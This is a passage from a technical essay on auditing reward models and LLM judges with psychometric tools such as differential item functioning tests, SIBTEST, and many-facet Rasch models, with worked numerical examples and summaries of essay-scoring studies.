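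The delta of −1.53 is just past the second boundary, but it is only (1.53 − 1) / 0.43 = 1.2 standard errors beyond 1. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.64, so the result belongs in class B. With ten times as many responses and the same proportions, the standard error would fall to 0.14, putting delta 3.9 standard errors beyond 1 and the result in class C. Even 1.8 times as many responses would be enough to reach class C. Because the class can change with sample size while the reward model and its preference for length stay the same, an audit should report delta and its standard error as well as the class.

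Differences of this size are rare in professionally written exams. In Maeda and Lu's data, about 6% of questions had a value of 1 or more between male and female students, and 1.2% had a value of 1.5 or more. The question writers had followed fairness guidelines, which nobody applies to a reward model's training pairs.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because tiny differences become significant. Cichrová and colleagues simulated tests with 10,000 examinees per group and strong DIF in a few questions. Between 36% and 44% of the unbiased questions gave significant results, but all of these had effects in the negligible class. An auditor who can easily generate responses should expect significant results for many harmless cues and rely on effect size instead.

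The log-odds in this test differ from those in the Bradley-Terry model. A reward model normally gives a response the same score every time, so the odds in the table depend on how widely the rewards of different responses spread around the cut. If the rewards within a band follow a logistic distribution with scale s, a length bonus of d changes the log-odds by d/s.

| Bonus for length, d | Scale of the rewards, s | Change in log-odds | Size of delta | Class by size alone |
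|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.8 | C |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.4 | B |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | A |

The same bonus can therefore fall in any of the three classes. The class shows how much the cue matters compared with everything else that separates responses of similar quality.

### Logistic regression and non-uniform DIF

Logistic regression uses the quality rating directly instead of pooling the bands. With q for quality and z equal to 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one, the model is

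ln[P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁·q + β₂·z + β₃·q·z

where P is the chance of being above the cut. The coefficient β₂ measures uniform DIF, and β₃ measures non-uniform DIF by letting the cue's effect change with quality. The auditor first tests whether both are zero, then tests β₃ alone. If β₃ is negligible, the auditor drops it and reads the uniform effect from β₂.

With the three bands coded as −1, 0 and 1, β₃ is −0.03 with a standard error of 0.24, so there is no sign of non-uniform DIF. Without the β₃ term, β₂ is 0.65. Multiplying β₂ by 2.35 gives 1.53, the same size as the Mantel-Haenszel delta.

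The two methods can disagree completely when the effect of the cue changes direction. Suppose a second reward model gives these counts, again out of 100 in each cell:

| Quality band | Long, above | Short, above | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 25 | 2.0 |
| Middle | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| High | 60 | 75 | 0.5 |

The common odds ratio is 1, so the Mantel-Haenszel test detects no length bias. In the logistic regression, β₂ is 0 but β₃ is −0.69 with a standard error of 0.22. This reward model overrates weak long responses and underrates good long ones. In best-of-n selection, the winner usually comes from the high band, so the model would tend to reject good long responses even though its average length bias is zero.

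Non-uniform DIF is harder to detect than uniform DIF. Across the simulations by Cichrová and colleagues, which included samples as small as 100 per group, logistic regression missed 24% of the questions with uniform DIF and 47% of those with non-uniform DIF. An audit with a few hundred responses could easily miss a bias that affects only the best of them.

Regression methods suit reward models because they don't require a total test score. Martinková, Netík and Hladká (2024) note in *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive ShinyItemAnalysis Modules* that these methods accept other matching criteria. Free R packages, such as difR and difNLR, run the tests.

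Regression can also use length itself instead of a division into long and short. Berger and Tutz (2015), in *Detection of Uniform and Non-Uniform Differential Item Functioning by Item Focussed Trees*, extend the logistic model to continuous variables by replacing z with the variable's value. This version assumes that each extra unit of length changes the log-odds by the same amount. Their alternative, a decision tree, searches for the points where the effect changes and tests whether each split is real by randomly shuffling the variable. A tree could show, for example, that a reward model penalises responses under 50 words but that length has no effect above that.

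### SIBTEST and competing measures of size

SIBTEST compares proportions instead of odds. In each band it takes the difference between the two groups' success rates, then averages the differences, weighting each by the band's share of all responses. In the first example this gives

β = (0.15 + 0.15 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.133

so a long response is about 13 percentage points more likely to be above the cut than a short one in the same quality band. The full method also adjusts each band's success rates for differences between the groups' quality distributions, which reduces the error from an unreliable matching variable. A version called crossing SIBTEST reverses the sign of the difference after the point where the advantage changes sides. For the second reward model, plain SIBTEST gives 0 and the crossing version gives 0.10.

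SIBTEST can also test several items together as a bundle, according to the review *Differential Item Functioning*. This is useful mainly for rubrics, because a single reward has no bundle of items to test.

Each method has its own measure of size and its own boundaries. For logistic regression, a common measure is how much R², the share of variation the model explains, increases when the cue is added. Cichrová and colleagues simulated 1,008 combinations of sample size, test length and other conditions, 1,000 times each, and proposed new boundaries to make the measures agree. The table applies the old and new boundaries to the first example, ignoring statistical significance.

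| Measure | Value | Old boundaries | Old result | New boundaries | New result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of delta | 1.53 | 1 and 1.5 | Large | Unchanged | Large |
| SIBTEST β | 0.133 | 0.059 and 0.088 | Large | 0.085 and 0.122 | Large |
| Increase in R² | 0.024 | 0.035 and 0.070 | Negligible | 0.010 and 0.021 | Large |

A reward model that the other two measures flag would have passed under the old R² boundaries. In the simulations of uniform DIF, the old boundaries put only 27% of the biased questions in the correct size class, while the new ones put 63% there. Non-uniform DIF has separate R² boundaries of 0.002 and 0.008. Cichrová and colleagues recommend their SIBTEST boundaries only for samples of at least 500, so the result for 300 responses of each kind is less certain.

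The same disagreement occurs in real data. In a survey of 180,553 adolescents, Cichrová and colleagues compared 11-year-olds and 15-year-olds with the same overall level of health complaints. By the old boundaries, the age difference on a question about sleeping difficulties was negligible, moderate or large, depending on the measure. An auditor should choose the measure and its boundaries before seeing the result.

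### Keeping the reward continuous

A cut treats a response that narrowly beats the reference answer the same as one that beats it by a wide margin. A regression on the reward itself avoids this:

r = a + b·q + d·z + g·q·z + e

Each prompt has its own a, which accounts for the prompt's offset. The coefficient b is the change in reward per unit of quality, d is the effect of the cue, g is how much that effect changes per unit of quality, and e is the residual. If the auditor subtracts the average from q, d is the effect of the cue on a response of average quality.

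Only differences between responses to the same prompt affect the estimate of d. Suppose a long response has a rating of 4 and a reward of 2.9, while a short response to the same prompt has a rating of 3 and a reward of 1.6. If each rating point adds 0.8 to the reward and g is 0, quality explains 0.8 of the 1.3 difference in reward, and the remaining 0.5 is this pair's estimate of d. Because the effect of length may vary from prompt to prompt, the auditor should calculate the standard error by resampling whole prompts, not single responses.

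The first example shows how much information the cut discards. If the rewards in each cell are normally distributed with the same spread, the counts imply that long responses score 0.42, 0.39 and 0.36 standard deviations higher than short ones in the three bands, or 0.39 on average. With the uncut rewards, this average would have a standard error of 0.08 and be 4.8 standard errors from zero, compared with 3.6 for the cut data. An auditor using the uncut rewards could reach 3.6 with about 170 responses of each kind instead of 300.

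Questions scored in three or more categories need a different rule for the size classes. Maeda and Lu divide the matched difference by the standard deviation of all the scores. If the difference is significantly different from zero, class B starts at 0.17 and class C at 0.25. Under the same assumptions, the first example gives about 0.34, which is in class C. The cut version of the same data was in class B because, for class C, the rule for delta requires a significant difference from 1.

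The one advantage of a cut is that multiplying all the rewards by a constant doesn't change the result. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss produces rewards in logits, so d can be interpreted directly, but other training objectives produce other scales. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* reports accuracy and log-odds for this reason. An auditor comparing several reward models can instead divide each model's rewards by their standard deviation within prompts before running the regression.

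This regression tests whether a trained model predicts different scores for groups with the same true level, which *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias (MLMB)* calls measurement bias. Existing work on reward models often reports a simple correlation instead. On RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues found rank correlations between length and reward of 0.37 for an AllenAI reward model and 0.27 for one from Skywork, both based on 8-billion-parameter Llama models. These correlations do not hold quality constant, so they mix bias with impact. Since the benchmark labels responses as correct or incorrect, adding that label as q would bring the analysis closer to a DIF test.

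### Testing many cues at once

If an auditor tests 20 independent cues at the 5% level and none of them has an effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial on DIF, recommends the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged cues.

Stewart and colleagues audited language models on HarmBench. For each prompt, they sorted the models into three bands by overall tendency to refuse and calculated a Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio comparing 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They could not rely on the usual chi-squared test because each band had so few models.

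Instead, they simulated 5,000 datasets from a fitted model in which the developer made no difference, keeping each model's developer label fixed. They recorded the largest log odds ratio for any prompt in each dataset and used the 95th percentile of these maximums as the threshold for the real data. If the simulation was realistic, there was only a 5% chance of flagging even one prompt by accident.

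The number of prompts flagged depended heavily on the threshold. When the researchers matched models on the single overall score, 94 of the 398 prompts exceeded a 95% threshold set separately for each prompt, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Only 13 exceeded the stricter threshold. A logistic regression with a similar simulated threshold flagged 17.

The audit also compared closed models with open-weight ones. Closed models passed 78% of the prompts and open-weight models passed 51%, but no prompt exceeded the stricter threshold for differential item functioning. The large gap in average scores was consistent with impact alone, meaning a real difference in ability between the two groups.

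For a reward model, an auditor can build a similar threshold by shuffling the cue labels. The auditor shuffles them only among responses to the same prompt in the same quality band, which preserves the link between the cue and quality but breaks any direct link between the cue and the reward. Keeping each response's cue labels together also preserves the correlations between cues. The auditor repeats the shuffle a few thousand times, records the largest test statistic across all cues each time, and uses the 95th percentile of these maximums as the threshold.

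Stewart and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses that also matter for reward models. They counted a response as a pass only if two LLM judges both gave it a perfect score, which discards the differences between lower scores. Models from one developer also share training methods, so they are not independent examinees. Responses written by the same language model are not independent either.

### Checks on LLM judges and essay-scoring engines

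The closest published test for a continuous score is a length probe for LLM judges. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated scores from 0 to 5 for 120 emails in which learners of English asked a professor for more time. The simulated raters were three people and three LLM judges. Each judge scored every email five times with each of four wordings of the instructions. Kishore built a preference for longer emails into the judges' scores but not into the human scores.

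The usual checks did not reveal the length bias. Repeated runs of the same judge and wording agreed closely, with reliabilities between 0.91 and 0.94. The judges' combined score correlated at 0.88 with the average human score, and the two had almost the same mean. Kishore then subtracted the human average from the judges' score for each email and regressed the difference on length. The difference rose by 0.23 points (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.32) for each standard deviation of length, about 9.5 words. The data are simulated, so this result shows that the probe can detect a bias but doesn't show how large the bias is in real judges.

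Subtracting the human score is equivalent to fixing b at 1 in the regression above. Random error in the human ratings then doesn't produce a false length bias, because the error is part of the outcome and not of the matching variable. But subtraction works only if both scorers use the same scale. A reward model's scores have a different spread, so the auditor would first have to convert them to the human scale, and a mistake in that conversion would leave part of the real quality difference in the result.

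Studies of essay scoring sometimes compare how strongly human and LLM scores correlate with length instead. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that human scores on the ASAP 2.0 essay dataset correlated at 0.71 with length, and found no sign that the LLM scorer rewarded length more than human raters did. On another dataset, ELLIPSE, the LLM's correlation with length was 0.33, moderately higher than the human correlation. This comparison is weaker than Kishore's probe because random error lowers a scorer's correlation with everything, including length. A biased but erratic scorer could therefore appear less sensitive to length than a careful human.

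Testing organisations have a fuller set of checks for essay-scoring engines. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) recommends comparing average human and machine scores within each group of test takers, and comparing how well the two agree across groups. It also suggests running separate DIF analyses on the human scores and the machine scores. If DIF appears only in the machine scores, the engine is the likely source. If it appears in both, the cause may be the essay task or the human ratings used to train the engine.

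An auditor could also apply the double analysis to reward models by using verified correctness as the matching variable, putting human ratings and rewards on a common scale, and running the regression on each. This would show the human raters' preference for length and the reward model's separately, whereas matching on the human ratings shows only the difference between them.

*Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* distinguishes DIF-style checks, which compare how scorers behave for equally good essays, from checks for predictive bias, which examine whether a score predicts an outside result equally well for different groups. A reward model could pass one check and fail the other. For example, it might add the same bonus to every long response but rank long responses less accurately than short ones.

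Suk and Han (2023), in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, adapt DIF to algorithms and call the result differential algorithmic functioning. Their definition uses a decision, a "fair" variable that may legitimately affect it, and a protected variable, such as race or gender, that should not. An algorithm shows differential functioning if its decisions vary with the protected variable among people with the same value of the fair one. As with DIF, the difference can be uniform or non-uniform. The definition requires only one decision per person, not a test with many items, so it fits a reward model well. The reward serves as the decision, quality as the fair variable, and the cue as the protected variable.

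### Rubric criteria as test items

Some developers train language models with a rubric instead of a scalar reward model. An LLM judge gives a yes/no verdict on whether a response meets each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into one reward. An auditor can therefore treat each criterion as an exam question and test it for differential item functioning, matching responses on the remaining criteria. The test results apply to the LLM judge and the wording of the criteria, not to a scalar reward model.

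Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) provide most of the statistical framework in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. A rubric reward is usually the points a response earns for the criteria it meets, divided by the points available. Their method instead gives each criterion a difficulty and a discrimination (how sharply the chance of passing rises with quality), then finds the quality level that best explains all the verdicts. They also predict each verdict from the others. Testing for DIF only requires adding the cue to that prediction.

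Suppose a rubric for the parking-fine question has five criteria, and the auditor tests "names the deadline for the appeal". Among responses that meet exactly three of the other four, 70 of 100 long responses and 52 of 100 short ones pass. The odds ratio is (70/30) / (52/48) = 2.15. The auditor repeats this for each count from zero to four and combines the results with the Mantel-Haenszel formula. If the criterion carries 20% of the points and the gap in pass rates averages 18 percentage points, the gap adds 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.036 to the average reward of long responses, on a scale from 0 to 1.

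Leaving the tested criterion out of the matching score keeps that criterion's bias out of the score, but it can produce false DIF. *Differential Item Functioning* explains that under the Rasch model, in which all items discriminate equally, the total over all the items contains all the information the answers give about ability. Matching on that total therefore produces no false DIF when the items are fair, even if one group is better on average. But if the matching score uses only the four remaining criteria, their reliability is 0.5, and long responses are 0.5 logits better on average, the false difference is about 0.25 logits. An auditor can run the test with and without the tested criterion in the matching score and treat a criterion with suspicion if only one version flags it.

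The remaining criteria may also predict the tested criterion poorly. In experiments by Yazdani and colleagues, the verdicts on the other criteria ranked a response that passed a criterion above one that failed it 65.8% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. A long rubric or an outside quality measure would give a better match.

Criteria can also overlap, which violates the method's assumption that verdicts are independent once quality is known. For example, a response that names the deadline is more likely to explain what happens if someone misses it. Bias in two such criteria can go undetected, because a bias in one also raises the matching score for the other. Testing them as a bundle with SIBTEST avoids this. An auditor could bundle all the criteria that require something to be present and match on the rest, as long as the two sets measure the same kind of quality.

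A flagged criterion is not necessarily unfair. *Checking Equity* describes a Czech medical school entrance exam in which women did better on a question about childhood illnesses than men with similar overall scores. The faculty kept the question because doctors need that knowledge. Long responses may pass "gives a worked example" more often because more of them contain one, and the developer may want to reward that. If the judge passes long responses that contain no example, the criterion is biased.

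The main obstacle is having too few responses. Maeda and Lu say an ordinary DIF analysis needs hundreds or even thousands of examinees per group for each question. Yazdani and colleagues sample eight responses per prompt at each training step, and each prompt has its own rubric, so no criterion has nearly enough responses. An auditor could generate several hundred responses to a few prompts, or use one general rubric for all prompts. The auditor could also pool similar criteria from different prompts, such as all those that require a warning, and give each its own difficulty in the regression.

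## Comparing severity across scorers: the many-facet Rasch model

A DIF test examines one scorer at a time. An auditor with several scorers can also compare their severity, or general harshness. Average scores are a poor measure of severity, because a scorer with a low average may be harsh or may have scored weaker responses. The many-facet Rasch model separates these explanations by estimating response quality and scorer severity together.

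Researchers have applied it to human raters, LLM judges and trained text classifiers. Reward models need some extra preparation because their output is continuous.

### The equation

When rater j scores response n on criterion i, the model gives the log-odds of category k over the category just below it:

ln[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = qₙ − δᵢ − sⱼ − τₖ

- qₙ is the quality of the response.
- δᵢ is the difficulty of the criterion. Raters give fewer high scores on a difficult criterion.
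- sⱼ is the severity of the rater.
- τₖ is the threshold of category k, which is how hard it is to get k instead of k − 1.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the same equation and credits it to Linacre (1989). It also describes frameworks that treat an automated scorer as one more rater and require its developers to demonstrate its agreement, severity and fairness.

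Suppose raters use a scale from 0 to 3 with thresholds of −1.5, 0 and 1.5, and a response has quality 1 on a criterion of difficulty 0. For a rater with severity 0, the log-odds of the three steps up the scale are 2.5, 1 and −0.5. For a rater with severity 1, each is one logit lower.

| Rater's severity | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 2 | Chance of 3 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
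| 0 | 2% | 18% | 50% | 30% | 2.09 |
| 1 | 9% | 41% | 41% | 9% | 1.50 |

The harsher rater scores this response 0.59 points lower on average. For a response of quality 4, the difference would be only 0.12 points, because both raters would usually give it a 3. A constant difference in logits therefore produces a difference in points that varies with the quality of the response.

This version uses the same thresholds for every criterion, while the partial credit version gives each criterion its own. Both assume that a rater is equally severe towards every response, so a rater who is harsh only towards one group violates this assumption.

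### Estimation and links between raters

The software has to estimate all the other quantities at once from the ratings alone. In a Rasch model, a response's total score contains all the information that the ratings give about its quality, as Thomas Eckes explains in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009). Likewise, a rater's total contains all the information that the ratings give about the rater's severity. Joint maximum likelihood, which the popular program FACETS uses, starts with rough estimates and calculates the total they predict for each response, criterion and rater. It then adjusts the estimates until the predicted totals match the actual ones. For example, if a rater's actual total is lower than predicted, the program raises its estimate of that rater's severity.

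Marginal maximum likelihood instead assumes that response qualities follow a distribution, such as a normal one, and estimates its shape. A third option is a mixed model, which treats both response qualities and severities as random draws and runs in general statistical software. Yang, Wang and Zhai (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge*, fitted one with the R package lme4.

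Adding 1 to every quality and every severity would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scale also needs a zero point. Analysts usually set the average severity and average criterion difficulty to zero.

Raters who scored different responses can be placed on the same scale only if a chain of shared responses connects them. The Council of Europe guide analyses essays from a German language exam, which 18 raters scored on three criteria. Most essays had two raters. One rater also scored two essays from each of the other 17 raters. Without that person's ratings, the panel would have split into three unconnected groups, and nobody could have told whether a group with low scores had harsh raters or weak essays. Reward models can avoid this problem because each of them can easily score every response, but any human raters in the same analysis still need links.

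### Reading the estimates

The severities of the 18 raters ranged from −2.24 to 2.40 logits, although all had received extensive training. For essays of average quality, the harshest rater's expected score was 3.00 and the most lenient rater's was 4.23, on a scale from 2 to 5. One examinee was scored by the two harshest raters and averaged 4.33, which rounds to 4. Correcting for severity raised this to 4.84, which rounds to 5. The correction changed the final level of 17.3% of examinees.

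These two raters gave identical scores to 60% of the essays they both scored, and their scores correlated at 0.84. They looked reliable on agreement statistics because they were harsh in the same way.

The separation ratio, G, is the spread of the raters' severities, corrected for estimation error, divided by the typical size of that error. In the German exam, G was 6.42. The formula (4G + 1)/3 converts this into about nine distinguishable levels of severity, and G²/(1 + G²) gives a reliability of 0.98. High reliability is good for examinees, but for raters it means they are not interchangeable. Because thousands of responses make the estimation error tiny, even trivial differences between reward models will produce a high G, so an auditor should look first at the size of the differences.

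Severity estimates are also relative to the other raters in the panel. *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025) compared two certified human raters with ten LLM judges on 120 essays by 30 American students of Chinese. On overall scores from 0 to 6, the most lenient rater was a human at −0.81 logits, and the harshest was Gemini 2.0 at 1.25. The other human was at −0.20, 0.61 logits harsher than the first.

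Jiao and colleagues treat a severity more than 0.3 logits from zero as notable. By that rule, ChatGPT 3.5 was lenient at −0.37, and Gemini 1.5 was acceptable at 0.23. But without Gemini 2.0 in the panel, resetting the average to zero would have raised all the other severities by about 0.11, making ChatGPT 3.5 acceptable at −0.26 and Gemini 1.5 too harsh at 0.34.

Severity also varied by criterion. DeepSeek V3 was lenient on task completion (−0.30) and harsh on language use (0.54). The published version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), adds that the sample is too small to rank the language models.

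### Infit and outfit

Fit statistics show how closely a rater's scores follow the model's predictions. For each rating, let x be the actual score, e the expected score and w the variance the model predicts. Then

outfit = average of (x − e)² / w

infit = Σ(x − e)² / Σw

Both should be close to 1. Higher values mean that a rater is more erratic than the model implies, and lower values mean that the rater is more predictable. The Council of Europe guide gives 0.5 to 1.5 as a common acceptable range and 0.7 to 1.3 as a stricter one.

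Outfit is much more sensitive than infit to isolated unexpected scores. In the example above, a rater with severity 0 should nearly always give a response of quality 4 a score of 2 or 3, so the predicted variance is only 0.075. If the rater gives it a 1, (x − e)² / w is about 49. Among 50 ratings, that single score adds almost 1 to the outfit. It adds only about 0.15 to the infit if the predicted variance averages 0.5.

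A low value is harder to interpret because it can result from a rater who stays in the middle of the scale, one who gives every criterion the same score, or two raters who confer. Jiao and colleagues found infits of 0.58 and 0.60 for their two human raters and suggest that both may have avoided extreme scores. The evidence for this is weak, because the same raters' infits rose to 0.83 and 0.73, inside the stricter range, when they scored three separate criteria.

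Fit also determines how far the severity estimates can be trusted. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that Rasch analysis requires the data to fit the model, instead of choosing a model to fit the data. The estimates are independent of which responses a rater scored only if the data meet this requirement.

### An audit of twelve LLM judges

The largest of these studies, Sunkavalli's audit of LLM judges, covers 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 are Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam, and 1,400 are English essays from the ASAP dataset. Twelve judges from four providers scored the Portuguese essays. Eleven scored the English ones, because the provider of Claude Sonnet 4 had withdrawn access by then. Each judge scored each essay three times. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. The audit cost about $460.

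On ENEM's scale from 0 to 1000, Llama 3.3 70B scored essays 30 points higher than the human reference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. The 219-point gap between them is equivalent to 2.72 logits. The two judges' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.50 and 0.53, so a developer choosing by correlation would have seen almost no difference between them.

The human ENEM scores came from websites that correct practice essays, with no record of who gave them. This makes the zero point uncertain but does not affect the differences between judges. The English essays provide a better comparison with people because two trained raters scored each one. In each of the four essay sets, the two raters' averages differed by 1% of the score range or less, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33%. Eleven judges naturally span a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli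 also compared standard deviations and found that the judges' were 8 to 15 times as large as the raters'.

Rewording the scoring instructions in Portuguese left the order of the judges mostly intact, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but in English the correlation was only 0.56. A judge's severity estimate may therefore apply only to the instructions used to obtain it.

Sunkavalli also divided the variation in the Portuguese scores among its sources:

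| Source | Share of variation | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | 56.7% | Some essays score higher than others on the same prompt |
| Judge | 16.7% | Some judges are harsher overall |
| Judge and essay | 14.3% | Judges disagree about particular essays |
| Repetition | 7.8% | The same judge gives the same essay different scores |
| Prompt | 3.5% | Some essay prompts get higher scores |
| Judge and prompt | 1.0% | Judges are harsher on some prompts than on others |

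Subtracting one number from each judge's scores removes the 16.7% due to severity but leaves the 14.3% due to disagreement about particular essays. Repeating the scoring reduces only the 7.8%. Sunkavalli tested 11 judges for the effect of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words, and found that it accounted for 38% to 100% of that part.

The infit values were between 0.11 and 0.78, so the scores were far more predictable than they would be under the Rasch model. Sunkavalli attributes this to the five criterion scores moving together within each essay, and uses the model only descriptively. The severity findings don't depend on the model, because every judge scored every Portuguese essay and the judges' average scores can be compared directly. Those averages rank them in the same order as two different estimation methods did.

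Sunkavalli also tested whether severity distorts the ranking of judges by their agreement with humans. Correcting for severity reversed the order of 16 pairs of judges, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement measure, and chance alone could produce a reversal of up to 0.107. The test therefore found no effect, though it could have missed a small one.

### What a single severity leaves out

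One number per judge is enough only if the judge is equally harsh on good and bad responses. On the Portuguese essays, the judges' scores averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest. Judges that squeeze scores towards the middle would produce this pattern, but so would random error in the human scores. The essays with the lowest human scores include some that the human rater underrated, and a second scorer will tend to rate those higher, an effect called regression to the mean.

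To check, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by the first human rater's score and compared the judges with the second rater, whose errors are independent of the grouping. In two of the four essay sets, all 11 judges were still harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, while a control comparison between the two human raters showed the opposite tendency. Of the other two sets, one showed no such pattern and one showed the reverse. Judges' severity can therefore change with essay quality, but how it changes depends on the essays, and the ENEM figures overstate the change.

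The audit also examined halo, where a rater's general impression of an essay makes the scores for separate criteria more alike. It measured halo as the average correlation between criteria in the residuals, the parts of the scores that the Rasch model does not explain. This correlation was 0.26 for the judges on the Portuguese essays and 0.15 for human raters on the English ones, which suggested more halo in the judges.

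Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same English essays on the same criteria as the human raters, and the result reversed. The judges' median halo value was 0.19 on one essay set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two humans, and 0.37 on the other, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. The human values ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when analysed alone, but from 0.36 to 0.59 when analysed with the judges. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. Halo values from different datasets or analyses are not comparable.

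A reward model with a single output has no halo, but one with separate outputs for helpfulness, accuracy and other attributes could have it. Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved halo in the LLM judges. This remedy is not available for a reward model that calculates all its outputs in one pass.

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) studied the residuals for individual responses. They fitted one Rasch model to eight human raters and another to 17 LLM judges, all of whom had scored 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. For each summary and criterion, they averaged the absolute difference between a group's actual and predicted ratings, which they call residual hardness. It is high when the group's ratings remain scattered after accounting for summary quality, rater severity and criterion difficulty.

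Human and LLM estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but their estimates of residual hardness correlated at only 0.15. With only the three expert raters and the seven larger judges, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was 0.09 for hardness. Some of this gap is probably noise, since averaging over a few raters measures hardness imprecisely.

The differences between criteria are less likely to be noise. Cong and colleagues called a rating task hard if its residual hardness was above the median for that group of raters. For consistency (whether the source article supports the summary), 75% of the tasks were hard for the LLM judges and 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. An auditor can use large residuals to choose responses for human review, but absolute residuals have no sign, so they do not show whether a cue raises or lowers the score.

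### New versions and recalibration

A severity estimate can expire when the scorer changes. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges on the same Portuguese essays:

| Change | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

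All five shifts were larger than chance would produce, and their direction varied even within the Sonnet family. Agreement with humans changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay the same while severity moved. The judges ran on a hosted platform, so some of the shifts may have come from changes in the platform's software rather than in the models.

Rescoring 20 fixed essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift took about 100 essays.

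Sunkavalli then tried to correct severity using essays with human scores. Before correction, the judges' typical error on other essays was 191 points. Subtracting each judge's average deviation reduced it to 167 points with 10 human-scored essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. A linear correction, which also adjusts the spread of the scores, reduced it to 154 points with 100 essays. Matching the two distributions percentile by percentile was worse, at 178, because it overfitted the small sample. The remaining error is mostly disagreement about particular essays, plus error in the human scores.

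The correction mattered most when a pass mark was applied. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%, judged against the human scores. Subtracting the average deviation reduced wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes to 16%. Total errors fell from 57% to 26%.

### Continuous rewards

The Rasch equation requires ordered categories, so an auditor has to cut a reward model's scores into categories or use a linear model instead. Raw rewards may not be comparable across prompts, which is a reason to make the cuts within each prompt, but doing so can remove the difference in severity that the auditor wants to measure. In the following example, model B scores each of four responses to one prompt exactly 1 point lower than model A does.

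| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Reward from B | 1.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| A, cut at its own median | High | High | Low | Low |
| B, cut at its own median | High | High | Low | Low |
| A, cut at the joint median | High | High | High | Low |
| B, cut at the joint median | High | Low | Low | Low |

With separate cuts, each model has two high scores and two low ones, so both appear equally severe. Cutting at each model's score for a reference answer has the same effect, because a harsh model also scores the reference answer lower. These categories are still useful for estimating response quality and finding a model whose rankings don't fit the others, but they contain no information about overall severity.

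A joint cut preserves severity, but it requires the models to use the same units, and it counts any prompt offset that differs between models as severity on that prompt. Every kind of cut also discards the size of differences within a category.

The linear counterpart keeps the rewards as they are:

r = m + qₙ − sⱼ + cⱼₚ + e

Here m is the overall average, qₙ is the quality of the response, and sⱼ is the severity of reward model j. The term cⱼₚ is the model's extra leniency on prompt p, which averages zero over the prompts, and e is the residual. There is no criterion term because a standard reward model gives only one score. If every model scores every response, a model's severity is the overall average minus that model's average. In the example the overall average is 0.25, so A's severity is −0.5 and B's is 0.5.

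The auditor should first divide each model's rewards by their standard deviation within prompts, as in the regression for a single cue. The auditor should not also subtract each model's average, as standardising normally does, because that would set every severity to zero.

The variation in cⱼₚ shows how far a single severity applies across prompts. It was 1% of the total for Sunkavalli's LLM judges, but it could be much larger for reward models trained on pairs, because the loss doesn't constrain each prompt's offset. If it is large, the severity describes only the average over the audited prompts, and its standard error should come from resampling whole prompts.

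The linear model has no thresholds, so it cannot show whether a reward model bunches its scores in one part of the scale. It also gives extreme rewards a lot of influence. Each reward model's residual variance replaces infit as a sign of unusual scoring. Rasch fit statistics would be hard to interpret anyway, since they assume random variation that a deterministic reward model does not have. Sunkavalli found that plain averages and Rasch estimates put the judges in the same order, which suggests that the linear model loses little when every scorer rates every response.

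### What severity means for a reward model

A reward model trained on preference pairs has no fixed standard for its scores, so retraining it on the same data could change its severity without making its choices better or worse.

A scorer trained on individual labels does learn a standard, but it may not be the one its human raters used. In the study by Yang and colleagues, three people, GPT-4, and a classifier trained on human-labelled responses scored science teachers' comments on classroom videos. The classifier scored more harshly than all three people, and GPT-4 more leniently. The gaps were much wider for comments on how a teacher responded to students than for comments on the students' ideas.

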